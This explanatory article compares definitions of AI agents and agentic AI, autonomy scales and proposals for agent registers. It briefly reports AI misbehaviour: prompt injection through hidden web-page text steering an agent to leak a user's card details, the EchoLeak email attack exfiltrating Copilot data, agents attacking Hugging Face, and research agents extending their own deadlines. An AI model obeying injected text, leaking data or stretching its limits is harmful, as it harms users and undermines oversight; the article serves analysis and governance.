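# Defining agentic AI and keeping a register of the systems that qualify

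## What AI agents are and why people want a list of them

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions towards a goal with some independence from its user. Current agents search the web, write and run software, send messages and spend money. An assistant answers questions or drafts text on request, but its user takes any further action. People disagree about how to distinguish agents from assistants, and this has practical effects because governments, companies and researchers have begun to compile registers of AI agents, which are maintained lists of systems with facts about each.

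Interest in such lists has grown with the number of agents. In July 2026, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, reported that more than 50% of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had grown by more than 1,700% (cited in Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026). The first figure includes all automated programs, most of which nobody would call agents.

### One trip, booked two ways

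For example, a user might need to be in Lisbon on a Tuesday morning and have 600 euros to spend. If the user asks an assistant, a language model writes a suggested itinerary. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to follow instructions. To book the trip, the user opens an airline's website, checks the fare, enters a card number and pays. If the itinerary includes a flight that no longer runs, the user finds out before paying.

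An agent can use the same language model as a chatbot. It differs in its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold first assembles one text from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a description of the available tools, such as a flight search and a payment service. From this text the model produces a tool call, a request in a fixed format for other software to do something, such as search for flights to Lisbon on Monday evening. The model cannot reach the airline itself, so the scaffold passes the tool call to the search service and adds the results to the text that the model receives next. The model then makes another tool call, perhaps to compare hotels, and the cycle repeats until a tool call pays for the ticket.

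The model's context is the text available to it at any moment. Memory is what the scaffold stores and later returns to the context, such as the fares already ruled out or the seat the user preferred last year.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the loop into observing, understanding, deciding and acting. The words are labels for the places where something can go wrong and don't imply that the software thinks as a person does. On the Lisbon trip, an agent might overlook an arrival time in the search results (observing) or miss that a Tuesday morning meeting means flying on Monday (understanding). It might pick a non-refundable fare for a user whose plans are uncertain (deciding), or pay twice because the payment page was slow (acting). The cause may also lie outside the model. In an attack that security researchers call prompt injection, a web page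 contains hidden text that the model treats as an instruction. Such text on a hotel's page could lead the agent to send the user's card details to a stranger.

The practical difference, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), is that a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on what it wrote, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. Many products fall between the two. For example, one that searches live fares, fills in the passenger's name and stops at the payment page has made several tool calls, but the user still buys the ticket.

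### Older meanings of "agent"

Researchers imagined much the same in-between product thirty years ago and called it an agent. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), a survey of the field, opens with a few scenes from the future. In one, a "personal digital assistant" detects an email accepting its owner's conference paper, consults travel databases without being asked, and presents the cheapest options, but doesn't buy anything.

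Their "weak notion" of agency has four parts:

- autonomy, or operating without direct human intervention;
- social ability, or interacting with other agents and perhaps people;
- reactivity, or responding in good time to changes in the environment;
- pro-activeness, or taking the initiative towards a goal.

A booking agent today that waits for a request and then spends 600 euros shows less initiative than the 1995 program but has much more effect. Wooldridge and Jennings also described a stronger notion of agent, common among AI researchers, that adds concepts usually applied to people, such as belief, intention and obligation. They did not think disagreement over terminology had to delay anyone's work, but they warned that without some discussion "agent" might become a "noise" term.

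The best-known textbook definition is broader. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a thing counts as an agent if one can regard it as using sensors to perceive its surroundings and actuators to affect them. For software, the sensors may be keystrokes and network packets, and the actions may be writing a file or showing something on a screen. An agent's behaviour is a function f: P* → A, where P* is the set of possible sequences of percepts (everything perceived so far) and A is the set of actions. A thermostat's function is a single rule that turns the heating on if the latest reading is below the chosen temperature and off otherwise. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides adapted from the book, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots.

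Russell and Norvig accepted this breadth. In a later edition of the chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, they remark that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", though this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They present the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. A register has to make that division because it must either include or exclude each system.

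*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) objected that if all input counts as sensing and all output as acting, every program is an agent. Franklin and Graesser reviewed ten existing definitions and suspected that each had grown out of the examples its author had in mind. Their own definition requires a system to be part of an environment, and to sense it and act on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program fails two of these conditions, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as the user types might pass. Franklin and Graesser acknowledged that a thermostat passes, and thought the resulting class too large to be useful without further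 restrictions.

The booking agent passes the test easily, because each search changes what the model receives next. The assistant is harder to classify than it looks, because its answer shapes what the user types next, and whether that counts as acting on an environment is a matter of opinion.

Franklin and Graesser also separated two everyday meanings of "agent", one who acts and one who acts for someone else with permission, and they built on the first. Lawyers care more about the second. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, to analyse what can go wrong when software acts for a user. Unlike a thermostat, such software has discretion, may have information that its user lacks, and cannot be assumed to be loyal.

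Authors have not agreed on a definition since. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article for the French data protection authority, notes that a February 2026 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, found around ten definitions. The term "agentic AI" is also ambiguous. Some authors use it for any AI system with agent-like properties, while the OECD, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, generally reserves it for several AI agents working together.

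### What a register is for

A register's purpose determines which facts its entries must hold. In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) found that China's register serves largely to approve systems before launch, while the United Kingdom's publishes what government bodies declare about their own systems. People have proposed registers of AI agents to assign responsibility, target inspections, respond to incidents, inform the public and support research.

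Suppose that the Lisbon agent paid with a stolen card. The airline has sold a ticket and has a record of the browser session, but it has nobody to sue. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, opens with the question "Which AI did it?" This is harder to answer for agents than for ordinary software because, as *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) points out, agents are cheap to create and cross organisational boundaries. In 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and were eventually traced to OpenAI. Hadfield and colleagues expect that an attacker who takes care to stay anonymous would be harder to trace.

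Some proposals would make registration work like a licence plate. Each agent carries an agent identifier, a label or cryptographic signature by which others can recognise it, and the register links that identifier to a legal person. For this purpose, an entry must name a legal person whom a court can reach and record what that person authorised. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) would set three levels of registration, with more requirements as the protection grows. Basic registration only assigns a unique identifier. Standard registration adds attributes, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists as the agent's function, responsible deployer, data access and autonomy class. Full registration also requires a surety bond, which guarantees that money is available to pay claims.

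An inspector has to act before anything has happened and cannot examine every agent. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* (2025) compares the task with that of the US Food and Drug Administration, which combines licensing with inspections and enforcement. To decide which agents to examine, the inspector needs to know what each one can do, including which accounts it can use, how much it may spend, and whether it has write access (permission to change files or records as well as read them). The declared purpose is a poor guide. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that risks often emerge when an agent enters a new setting or gains new abilities to act, and these risks may have little to do with its intended purpose. If someone in the finance department connects the booking agent to the company's bank account, its declared purpose is still travel, so a form that the provider fills in only at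 launch would miss the most important change. Kolt doubts that monitoring and enforcement will be effective anyway for agents that work at such speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

Incident response requires facts about a single run, so it helps to distinguish a deployment (one configured system that an organisation or person uses for a purpose) from an instance (one running copy of an agent). *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a security incident report should contain. Many of the items come in pairs, such as the tools available and the tools used, or the autonomy the design allowed and the autonomy the agent exercised at the time. A register can hold the design facts about a deployment in advance, but the tools used, the autonomy exercised and the full chain of who delegated the task to whom are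 recorded only in an instance's logs.

Logs also expire. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems, under rules now due to apply from December 2027, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short to catch an attack that builds up gradually. Without such records, investigators may be unable to tell why an attack worked. In 2025, for example, researchers found a flaw, called EchoLeak, that let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. Microsoft fixed it, but the public notices left out the information that would show why the model had complied. For people responding to an incident, the most useful entries in a register may be the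 system's exact version, a contact, and where the logs are kept and for how long.

People who apply for a benefit or a permit care less about an AI system's version number than about whether it plays a part in the decision and which official can overrule it. Registers written by the bodies that run the systems tend to record other information. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examined all 409 systems in Canada's federal AI register and found that the entries covered tools, developers, technical capabilities and efficiency but mostly left out human discretion and uncertainty.

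Researchers ask about the whole population of agents. Staufer and colleagues begin with questions that had no clear public answer: who develops the most impactful agents, in which domains people deploy them, how developers build and evaluate them, and what guardrails they add. To answer these questions, a register needs the same fields for every system, including those left blank, since a blank may show that a developer publishes nothing. Researchers can work from a sample if the rule for choosing it is clear, but the airline with the stolen card needs a register that includes the specific agent it is looking for.

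Serving all of these users with one public list is difficult. The logs that would explain an accident contain people's private messages, and operators may have legitimate reasons to keep their names from everyone except a court. Pi and colleagues found that China's regulator keeps most of the information it collects, and the public sees little beyond the developer and the stated purpose. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that a neutral third party could hold the sensitive data and release it only through due process of law, if an agent has caused harm. That would suit the airline but would do little for a researcher or a curious citizen.

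### Which systems qualify, and whether anyone can find them all

Any register of AI agents depends on which systems qualify and whether all of them can be found. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a paper on registers in Germany, similarly distinguishes between what counts as a system to register and what organisations register in practice.

The definition of an AI agent can change the length of a list many times over. Staufer and colleagues catalogued 30 products, while a web directory they consulted had more than 600. Neither figure is wrong, because each list has its own criteria for inclusion. Without a definition, no one can say how complete a register is, because coverage is the share of qualifying systems that the register lists.

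Even with a settled definition, the total number of agents would be hard to establish. The registration duty in the EU's AI Act covers a set of high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, and *Law at the Speed of AI* says most agents probably fall outside it. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, and that keep track of agents when they split into copies or merge. Werbach's scheme relies on legal protections to persuade people to register voluntarily. Those protections may well attract a travel company, but someone who runs an agent to use stolen cards has every reason not to register.

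## How current definitions of agentic AI differ

Most of the recent definitions of AI agents come from researchers who study how to govern agents, from public bodies, or from companies that sell tools for building them. Nearly all require an agent to act on something outside itself. They differ on what else a system needs to qualify, and on whether "agentic AI" means the same thing as "AI agents" or something larger.

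### Research definitions

Researchers who write about governance have tended to avoid saying where agents begin. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, instead named four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- underspecification, or how far it can reach a goal that operators or designers give it "without a concrete specification of how the goal is to be accomplished";
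- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world "without mediation or intervention by a human";
- goal-directedness, or how far it "acts as if it is designed/trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective";
- long-term planning, or how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

Chan and colleagues gave the example of a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system does all of this given only the topic, so the user no longer decides which papers are relevant. Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They also insisted that calling software an agent does not shift moral responsibility away from people.

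The same year, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defined "agenticness" as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". In a hypothetical example, a user asks for help baking a chocolate cake that evening, and the system works out the ingredients, finds sellers and has everything delivered with a printed recipe. The paper divides agenticness into four components: the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, the ability to adapt to unexpected circumstances, and "independent execution", which is how reliably the system reaches its goals with little human supervision.

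The two accounts look similar but can rank the same system differently, because Chan and colleagues measure effect and Shavit and colleagues measure something closer to competence (although they call agenticness distinct from performance on any one task). In another of the white paper's examples, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The agent would rank lower on reliably reaching its goals but not on directness of impact, since the mistaken purchase affects the world as directly as a correct one would. Anyone compiling a register of agents that could do damage would want to include unreliable agents too.

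Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science, published between 1995 and 2024. They found that each includes autonomy, a goal, and some effect on an environment, which they call efficacy. They added generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, although not every definition mentions it. They characterise AI agents as systems that pursue goals through actions of growing complexity and impact, "across multiple domains", and with little outside control. Read strictly, "multiple domains" excludes AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go, yet they describe it as a specialised AI agent.

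According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (2025), an advocacy group borrowed OpenAI's definition under the name "agenticity" and paired it with "agentiality", the degree to which a system has actual authority to represent its user. The second term brings back the idea of permission to act for someone, which the other research definitions mostly leave out. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* presents this as an example of a definition already used in public policy, but the policy paper it cites appears to share an author with the definition.

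### The OECD's count of features

In *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, an OECD working paper from February 2026, Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto compare existing definitions of "AI agent" and "agentic AI". They identify the features that appear most often in these definitions, examine how each source describes them, and match them to parts of the OECD's own definition of an AI system, which governments already use. That definition covers machine-based systems that have explicit or implicit objectives and infer from their input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence an environment. Its elements also include autonomy and adaptiveness.

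PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry, reported some of the counts. All 18 of the sources in the review cited objectives, and all 18 cited outputs, which were typically actions. Only four mentioned data and input. Aranda and Sugimoto class autonomy with objectives and outputs as prevalent. Influence on the environment and adaptiveness appear often but not universally, and inference also appears often, though many sources only imply it. (The figure of around ten definitions that Darous gives for the same paper may cover only those it sets out in full.)

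This kind of count records what authors chose to mention, and they may leave out features they take for granted. Data and input probably score low because authors assume every agent has them. The results also depend on which features are counted. Every feature in the OECD's count is also an element of its definition of an AI system, so an ordinary spam filter has most of them, since it has an objective, produces outputs and runs without anyone watching. An agent differs in that its outputs are typically actions. The count has no separate category for memory or planning, which many developers regard as central.

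*Lost in Definition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared leading companies' definitions on seven features: autonomy, reliance on a large language model, learning from feedback, memory, planning, collaboration and perception. Only autonomy was common to all the definitions, and the companies meant different things by it. IBM and Amazon Web Services describe a spectrum from agents that follow strict rules to agents that learn from past actions. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots. The consultancy McKinsey seems to include them, since it says that anyone who has asked a model for a sonnet probably knows a rudimentary version of an AI agent.

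Aranda and Sugimoto also concluded that "AI agent" and "agentic AI" have different meanings. In the OECD's summary, AI agents "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy", use tools when needed to pursue specific goals, and adapt as inputs and contexts change. Agentic AI "generally refers to systems composed of multiple co-ordinated AI agents". These can divide up tasks, collaborate, and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal human supervision, in more open-ended and less predictable settings.

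### Regulators' and developers' wording

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* gives one of the broadest definitions. An AI agent must be able to receive and process input from its environment and, based on that processing, carry out actions "that may interact with or affect their environment". The Commission's example of such an action is a function call (also known as a tool call). This definition doesn't mention a goal or autonomy, but the AI Act's general definition of an AI system includes both, and the Commission applies it to agents because the Act has no separate category for them.

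The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, starts with a definition almost as broad. It describes an agent in computing as software that carries out tasks "with varying levels of sophistication and automation", and gives automatic stock ordering as an example. Its Spanish counterpart, the AEPD, has a much narrower definition. In a passage that Darous quotes, it defines an AI agent as an AI system that "uses language models to achieve objectives". This would exclude AlphaGo. Waymo's driverless cars, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate among the more agentic systems they examine, would qualify only if they relied on a language model.

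In *Mind the Gap*, Jego (2026) examined eleven official and industry frameworks and the systems of six developers, and found technical errors throughout. One was confusing what a model can do with how developers build a system around it. The Lisbon assistant and booking agent, for example, could use the same model, so describing the model alone cannot distinguish them. Jego also objected to wording that attributes deliberation to software that predicts the next piece of text.

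Developers' definitions are written for programmers and are less consistent. OpenAI's *Building agents* describes an agent as an AI system with instructions, guardrails (what it should not do) and access to tools "to take action on the user's behalf". This definition doesn't require independence, but OpenAI's *Agents*, another page for developers, defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". A third OpenAI page adds planning, work with other agents, and context that lasts from one step to the next. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) settled on a shorter definition, "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where an LLM is a large language model. His definition comes close to describing the booking agent's scaffold.

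The table below compares the wording of eight definitions. "Yes" means the definition names the feature, and "implied" means the feature follows from something else in the definition.

| Definition | Autonomy | Goals | Planning | Action on an environment | Adaptation | Multiple agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, agency | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Shavit and colleagues, agenticness | yes | yes | implied | yes | yes | no |
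| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, AI agent | yes | yes | in advanced agents | yes | in advanced agents | no |
| OECD, AI agent | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| OECD, agentic AI | yes | yes | yes | yes | implied | yes |
| European Commission, AI agent | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| OpenAI, agent | no | implied | no | yes | no | optional |
| Willison, agent | implied | yes | no | yes | implied | no |

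Action on an environment is the only feature that appears in every row. Companies and regulators can also check it more easily than the other features, because they only need to establish whether a system has a tool that changes something.

Differences in wording make published figures hard to interpret. The OECD paper uses a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, that drew more than 49,000 responses. According to PPC Land, the survey defined AI agents as autonomous software that can operate with little or no direct human intervention. About half of respondents used agents or planned to, 38% had no such plans, and the rest used AI only as a "copilot" or to complete lines of code. Yet ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, a programming tool, were among the products that respondents most often used as ready-made agents. *Exploring Agentic AI Systems* (2025) also gives GitHub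 Copilot as its example of an agentic AI system, because it monitors a programmer's work and generates or modifies code in response. A respondent who used GitHub Copilot could therefore have been counted as using agents or not, depending on which definition they had in mind.

### One system or several

Chan and colleagues follow ordinary grammar, using "agency" for the property, "agent" for the role and "agentic" as the adjective. Shavit and colleagues likewise prefer "agentic AI systems" because it points to a property rather than a category. A single program can be agentic AI in this sense, but it generally doesn't qualify under the OECD's definition, which requires several agents working together.

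Darous concludes that public institutions generally seem to favour the second sense, but the definitions quoted in the same article vary. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, does favour it, describing AI agents as single systems and saying that agentic AI "goes further by coordinating multiple agents". The Commission says only that people "sometimes" use the term this way. The AEPD describes an agentic AI system as "one or more agents", so one is enough. The ICO says agentic AI arises when someone combines a language model with other tools, which doesn't require a second agent. CIANum, a French advisory body on AI and digital policy, uses a single definition for AI agents and agentic AI.

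The research literature is also split. France's national institute for digital research (Inria, 2026) cites a paper by Sapkota and colleagues whose title contrasts "AI Agents" with "Agentic AI". It also cites a survey by Acharya and colleagues whose title describes agentic AI as "autonomous intelligence for complex goals", without mentioning a team.

Shavit and colleagues' measure and the OECD's definition may classify an agent that works alone differently. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to new software. Over three days, the agent divides the job into steps, writes and tests code, changes its approach when a test fails, and switches over the live system without asking anyone. It has one model, one scaffold and one memory, and never exchanges messages with another agent. It is highly agentic by Shavit and colleagues' measure. It also has nearly everything the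 OECD associates with agentic AI, including task division, a complex objective, a long period of work and minimal supervision. But because it doesn't coordinate with other agents, it is an AI agent and not agentic AI under the OECD's wording, unless the word "generally" allows exceptions.

Conversely, a developer could split the Lisbon booking agent into one agent that searches for flights, one that searches for hotels, one that pays, and one that assigns work to the others. The new version would buy the same ticket with the same 600 euros, but it would now be a system of coordinated agents. OpenAI treats this kind of split as an engineering choice. It suggests separate agents where tasks don't overlap and involve long instructions or many tools, but advises against making this the usual solution. One agent can even use another as a tool. A developer could therefore move a product from one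 category to the other by reorganising its software, without changing what the product can do to anyone.

The four booking agents may not meet the rest of the OECD's description, since booking a trip is neither very complex nor very long. The OECD's wording combines structure (how many agents there are) with capability (how long and how freely they work). It fits large, capable teams well, but it is unclear whether a system qualifies if it has only the structure or only the capability.

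There are still good reasons to want a term for teams of agents. When one agent delegates to another, the second may act on the first one's mistake. Darous points out that decentralised operation makes it harder to work out who is responsible for what, and that a breach can spread to every service the agents use. Aranda and Sugimoto regard agentic AI as part of a social setting where agents must negotiate with each other, with people and with institutions. Evaluating one agent in isolation would miss much of this. Having two terms would also add little if "agentic AI" meant only "AI agents".

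However, teams of agents already have a name. Darous recounts that researchers were building "multi-agent systems" long before language models, for instance to simulate city traffic with each car as an agent. Calling such teams "agentic AI" duplicates the older term and leaves no obvious adjective for an agent that works alone. The single-system sense is also the safer rule for inclusion in a register, because the multi-agent sense would exclude a lone agent that controls a live customer database and could admit a cautious team of agents that only books hotels. The register can still record how many agents each system contains.

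Others think it is too early to settle on a definition. The European Commission describes the relation between "AI agent" and "agentic AI" as "still evolving", notes that "AI agent" has no legal definition, and calls its own thinking preliminary. *Agentic AI Project*, a page from the Japanese research institute NICT, also starts from the premise that there is no unified definition. One reason to wait is that products change within months, so a definition tied to today's designs could soon exclude the systems that matter most.

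CSIS argues that waiting to define agents also causes problems. It says industry is already writing "the first draft of what counts as an agent", and that companies have commercial reasons to define the term differently. A vendor can call simple automation an agent to charge more for it, or call a powerful tool an assistant to avoid scrutiny. A government department that asks for "agentic capabilities" without defining them may receive a chatbot, or a system that acts more independently than it expected. CSIS cites a survey in which 35% of organisations across 116 countries had begun to use agentic AI, but without a shared definition it is hard to know what kinds of systems these were. A register doesn't need to settle the general dispute as long as it states which definition it uses.

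### Who sets the goals

The research definitions mostly assume that people provide the goals. Chan and colleagues make this part of what they call underspecification, in which operators or designers choose the goal and the system works out how to reach it. They compare this to principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies what happens when a principal delegates work to an agent with different information and incentives. Shavit and colleagues also assume goals "defined by humans" and set aside fully autonomous systems that choose their own.

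According to PPC Land, the OECD paper describes autonomy as the capacity to act without direct human involvement, while agency involves a capacity for "independent goal formulation, long-term reasoning, and strategic adaptation". A thermostat, for example, can have autonomy without agency. The OECD's definition of an AI agent requires only some autonomy in pursuit of specific goals, so a system can be an AI agent without having agency.

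The definitions disagree partly because "goal" can mean either a final goal or a subgoal. On the Lisbon trip, the user chooses the destination, the day and the budget, and the agent sets itself smaller goals, such as finding a flight on Monday evening. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate the two on a scale of goal complexity. Systems from the middle of the scale upwards can break a complex goal into subgoals, but only those at the top can "generate its own goal structures in an unbounded way". A booking agent that does what its customer asked therefore shows independent goal formulation only if choosing subgoals counts.

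Standing instructions are harder to classify. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep its travel costs down, and four months later the agent starts negotiating with a hotel chain. A person chose the aim, but nobody asked for the negotiation, and perhaps nobody even thought of it. In Chan and colleagues' terms, the instruction was highly underspecified and the agent planned over a long period, which describes the case without claiming that the goal belongs to the software. This reading is also more practical for a register. A definition that required self-chosen final goals would exclude the booking agent and the database agent, and officials would have to decide whose goal a piece of software was pursuing. If the definition assumes that people provide the goals, officials only need to ask who gave the instruction.

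### Degree or kind

OpenAI's publications differ on whether agency is a matter of degree. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues saw "no clear line" between agents and systems like GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time. The company's current guide for developers counts a system as an agent if it has connections to other systems and acts on the user's input, but not if it only answers questions. A scale helps someone decide how closely to supervise a system, while a yes-or-no definition suits a programmer choosing tools, who needs to know only whether the system will act.

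Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set a minimum for agency and grade agents by degree above it. An agent must pursue a goal and be able to influence its environment. They apply this minimum inconsistently, because the lowest grade on their scale of impact describes "an AI agent" that can only observe. Chan and colleagues reject a yes-or-no definition, yet they write that factory robots are autonomous but "do not have agency", because the robots affect only what their makers intended. By their own four characteristics, a robot that welds car doors with no human in the loop should have at least a little agency.

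Talk of "more" and "less" agentic systems also assumes that one can rank them, which is not always possible. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems from 0 to 5 on each of their four dimensions. Three of the older systems they examined came out as follows:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
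| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Claude equals or exceeds AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension, so it is more agentic than either. Those two can't be ranked against each other this way, because AlphaGo is ahead on autonomy and behind on everything else. The grades therefore give only a partial order. To rank every pair, someone has to decide how much each dimension counts. If autonomy has weight w and each of the others has weight 1, AlphaGo scores 3w + 4 and ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2w + 8, so AlphaGo comes out ahead only when w is greater than 4. This scoring also assumes that the step from grade 1 to grade 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, which may not be true.

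Jego makes a related complaint that legal definitions treat autonomy as a single quantity that a system has more or less of. Writers outside law often use similar language. For example, Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, write of AI systems exercising "some degree of agency", which they describe as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. This is harmless as a general description, but it becomes a problem when a law or a register sets a threshold, because "agentic enough" has no meaning until someone has chosen which dimensions to measure and how to weight them.

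CSIS questions whether agency belongs to the system and favours a relational view, in which agency arises from the way people, institutions and technology work together. For example, a military staff might buy software sold as a simple planning assistant and later find that officers debate its proposals less than they once debated each other's, and that nobody knows who is responsible for a bad plan. The staff could not have predicted this from the software's features. CSIS therefore wants buyers to record where a system sits in a chain of decisions, what it can start without approval, and who is responsible for its actions.

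Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly conclude, on technical grounds, that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and where people use it. One company may let a product pay invoices, while another lets it only draft them. A register could record both descriptions if it listed each deployment, but not if it listed the product only once.

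## Autonomy: how much the system does without its user

Autonomy was the only feature common to all the company definitions that CSIS compared, but the word covers at least three things. A system may act without anyone's approval, run for a long time without input, or choose the means of reaching its goal. These often occur together, but each can occur without the others:

- A user switches off approvals in a programming agent and tells it to rename one file. The agent acts without approval, but it finishes in seconds and the user has already chosen the means.
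- An agent sorts ten thousand scanned letters overnight by fixed rules, and a clerk checks the result in the morning before any letter goes out. The agent runs for hours without input, but it follows someone else's method and nothing takes effect until the clerk agrees.
- The Lisbon booking agent decides which sites to search and which flights to compare, reports back within a minute, and asks before it pays. It chooses the means, but it neither runs for long nor spends money without approval.

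*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports five runs in which research agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before producing a first draft. The logs contain no requests for permission and no research advice. A person supplied an access key and opened the terminal. After the start message, the agents received only fixed messages from a managing agent, such as an instruction to resume after a usage limit. In three runs, the agent treated an old message as new and extended its deadline by up to 260 seconds.

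### Five levels, named after the user's role

Scales of automation are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea equipment, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example that shaped regulation. For AI agents that companies build in-house, it adopts the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025).

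Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". Under this definition, the developer chooses the level of autonomy, and a very capable agent can have little of it if it must consult its user before every action. They distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs continuously in the background without supervision.

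| Level | User's role | Controls the product must have | Examples, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | operator | the user manages the plan, and calls up or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | collaborator | user and agent can hand control to each other and see the same record of progress | OpenAI Operator |
| L3 | consultant | ways for the user to give detailed feedback, beyond simple approval | Gemini Deep Research |
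| L4 | approver | approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can adjust | Manus, Devin |
| L5 | observer | an emergency off switch | The AI Scientist |

Feng and colleagues show how the five levels differ by using the same request at each one. A user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level.

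At L1, the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers to complete lines of code when the user starts analysing data. At L2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, perhaps giving the agent the reading and keeping the data analysis. They work in parallel on a shared document. If the agent starts citing papers that don't exist, the user can take over its part.

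At L3, the agent leads, but it asks the user which areas of the literature to explore further and checks its references with them. The user can comment, pause the agent or request changes, but may be unable to edit its work directly. At L4, the agent shows its plan without asking for comments and picks the datasets itself. It contacts the user only to get a password or access key or to confirm the report's format. At L5, the same request produces a finished report with charts and code. The user can read the activity logs or shut the agent down, but can't redirect it.

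The scale combines the three kinds of autonomy. The main change from L1 to L3 is who chooses the means, and from L3 to L5 it is how often the agent has to stop for a person. Runs tend to be longer at higher levels, but no level specifies a duration. The overnight letter sorter therefore doesn't clearly fit any level. It plans nothing, like an L1 agent, but works alone until someone approves the result, like an L4 agent.

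Feng and colleagues also define a user as whoever makes the initial request, and this can be another AI agent. An agent could therefore be at L3 while consulting only other software, so a register using the scale would need to record whether the user is a person.

The level names can also be confusing, because another scale uses some of the same names differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale with one by Morris and colleagues, who name each level after the AI's role. For them, a "consultant" is an AI system that contributes only when a person calls on it, while for Feng and colleagues it is a person whom a fairly independent agent calls on. "Collaborator" is the third level on Morris and colleagues' scale and the second on Feng and colleagues'.

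### A second scale and a doubtful match

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the levels for self-driving cars. In their scale, the "principal" is the person or system that directs the agent. The last column below gives the level from Feng and colleagues with the closest description.

| Grade | What the system can do | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | act only as the principal dictates | none |
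| A.1, restricted | one automated task, with the rest under the principal's direct oversight | L1 |
| A.2, partial | a range of tasks, while the principal stays engaged and ready to take control | L2 |
| A.3, intermediate | most tasks independently, with the principal's input on critical decisions | L3 |
| A.4, high | all tasks in certain circumstances, with the principal's oversight outside them | L4 |
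| A.5, full | all tasks without oversight or control | L5 |

The two scales match least well at their highest levels. At A.4, a system's autonomy depends on circumstances, as with a car that drives itself only on certain roads, whereas at L4 it depends on which actions need approval. An L5 system still has an off switch, while an A.5 system is under no control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also describe what a system can do, whereas Feng and colleagues describe what its developer designed it to do. A capable agent that must ask before every step could therefore rate high on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale but only L1 on Feng and colleagues'.

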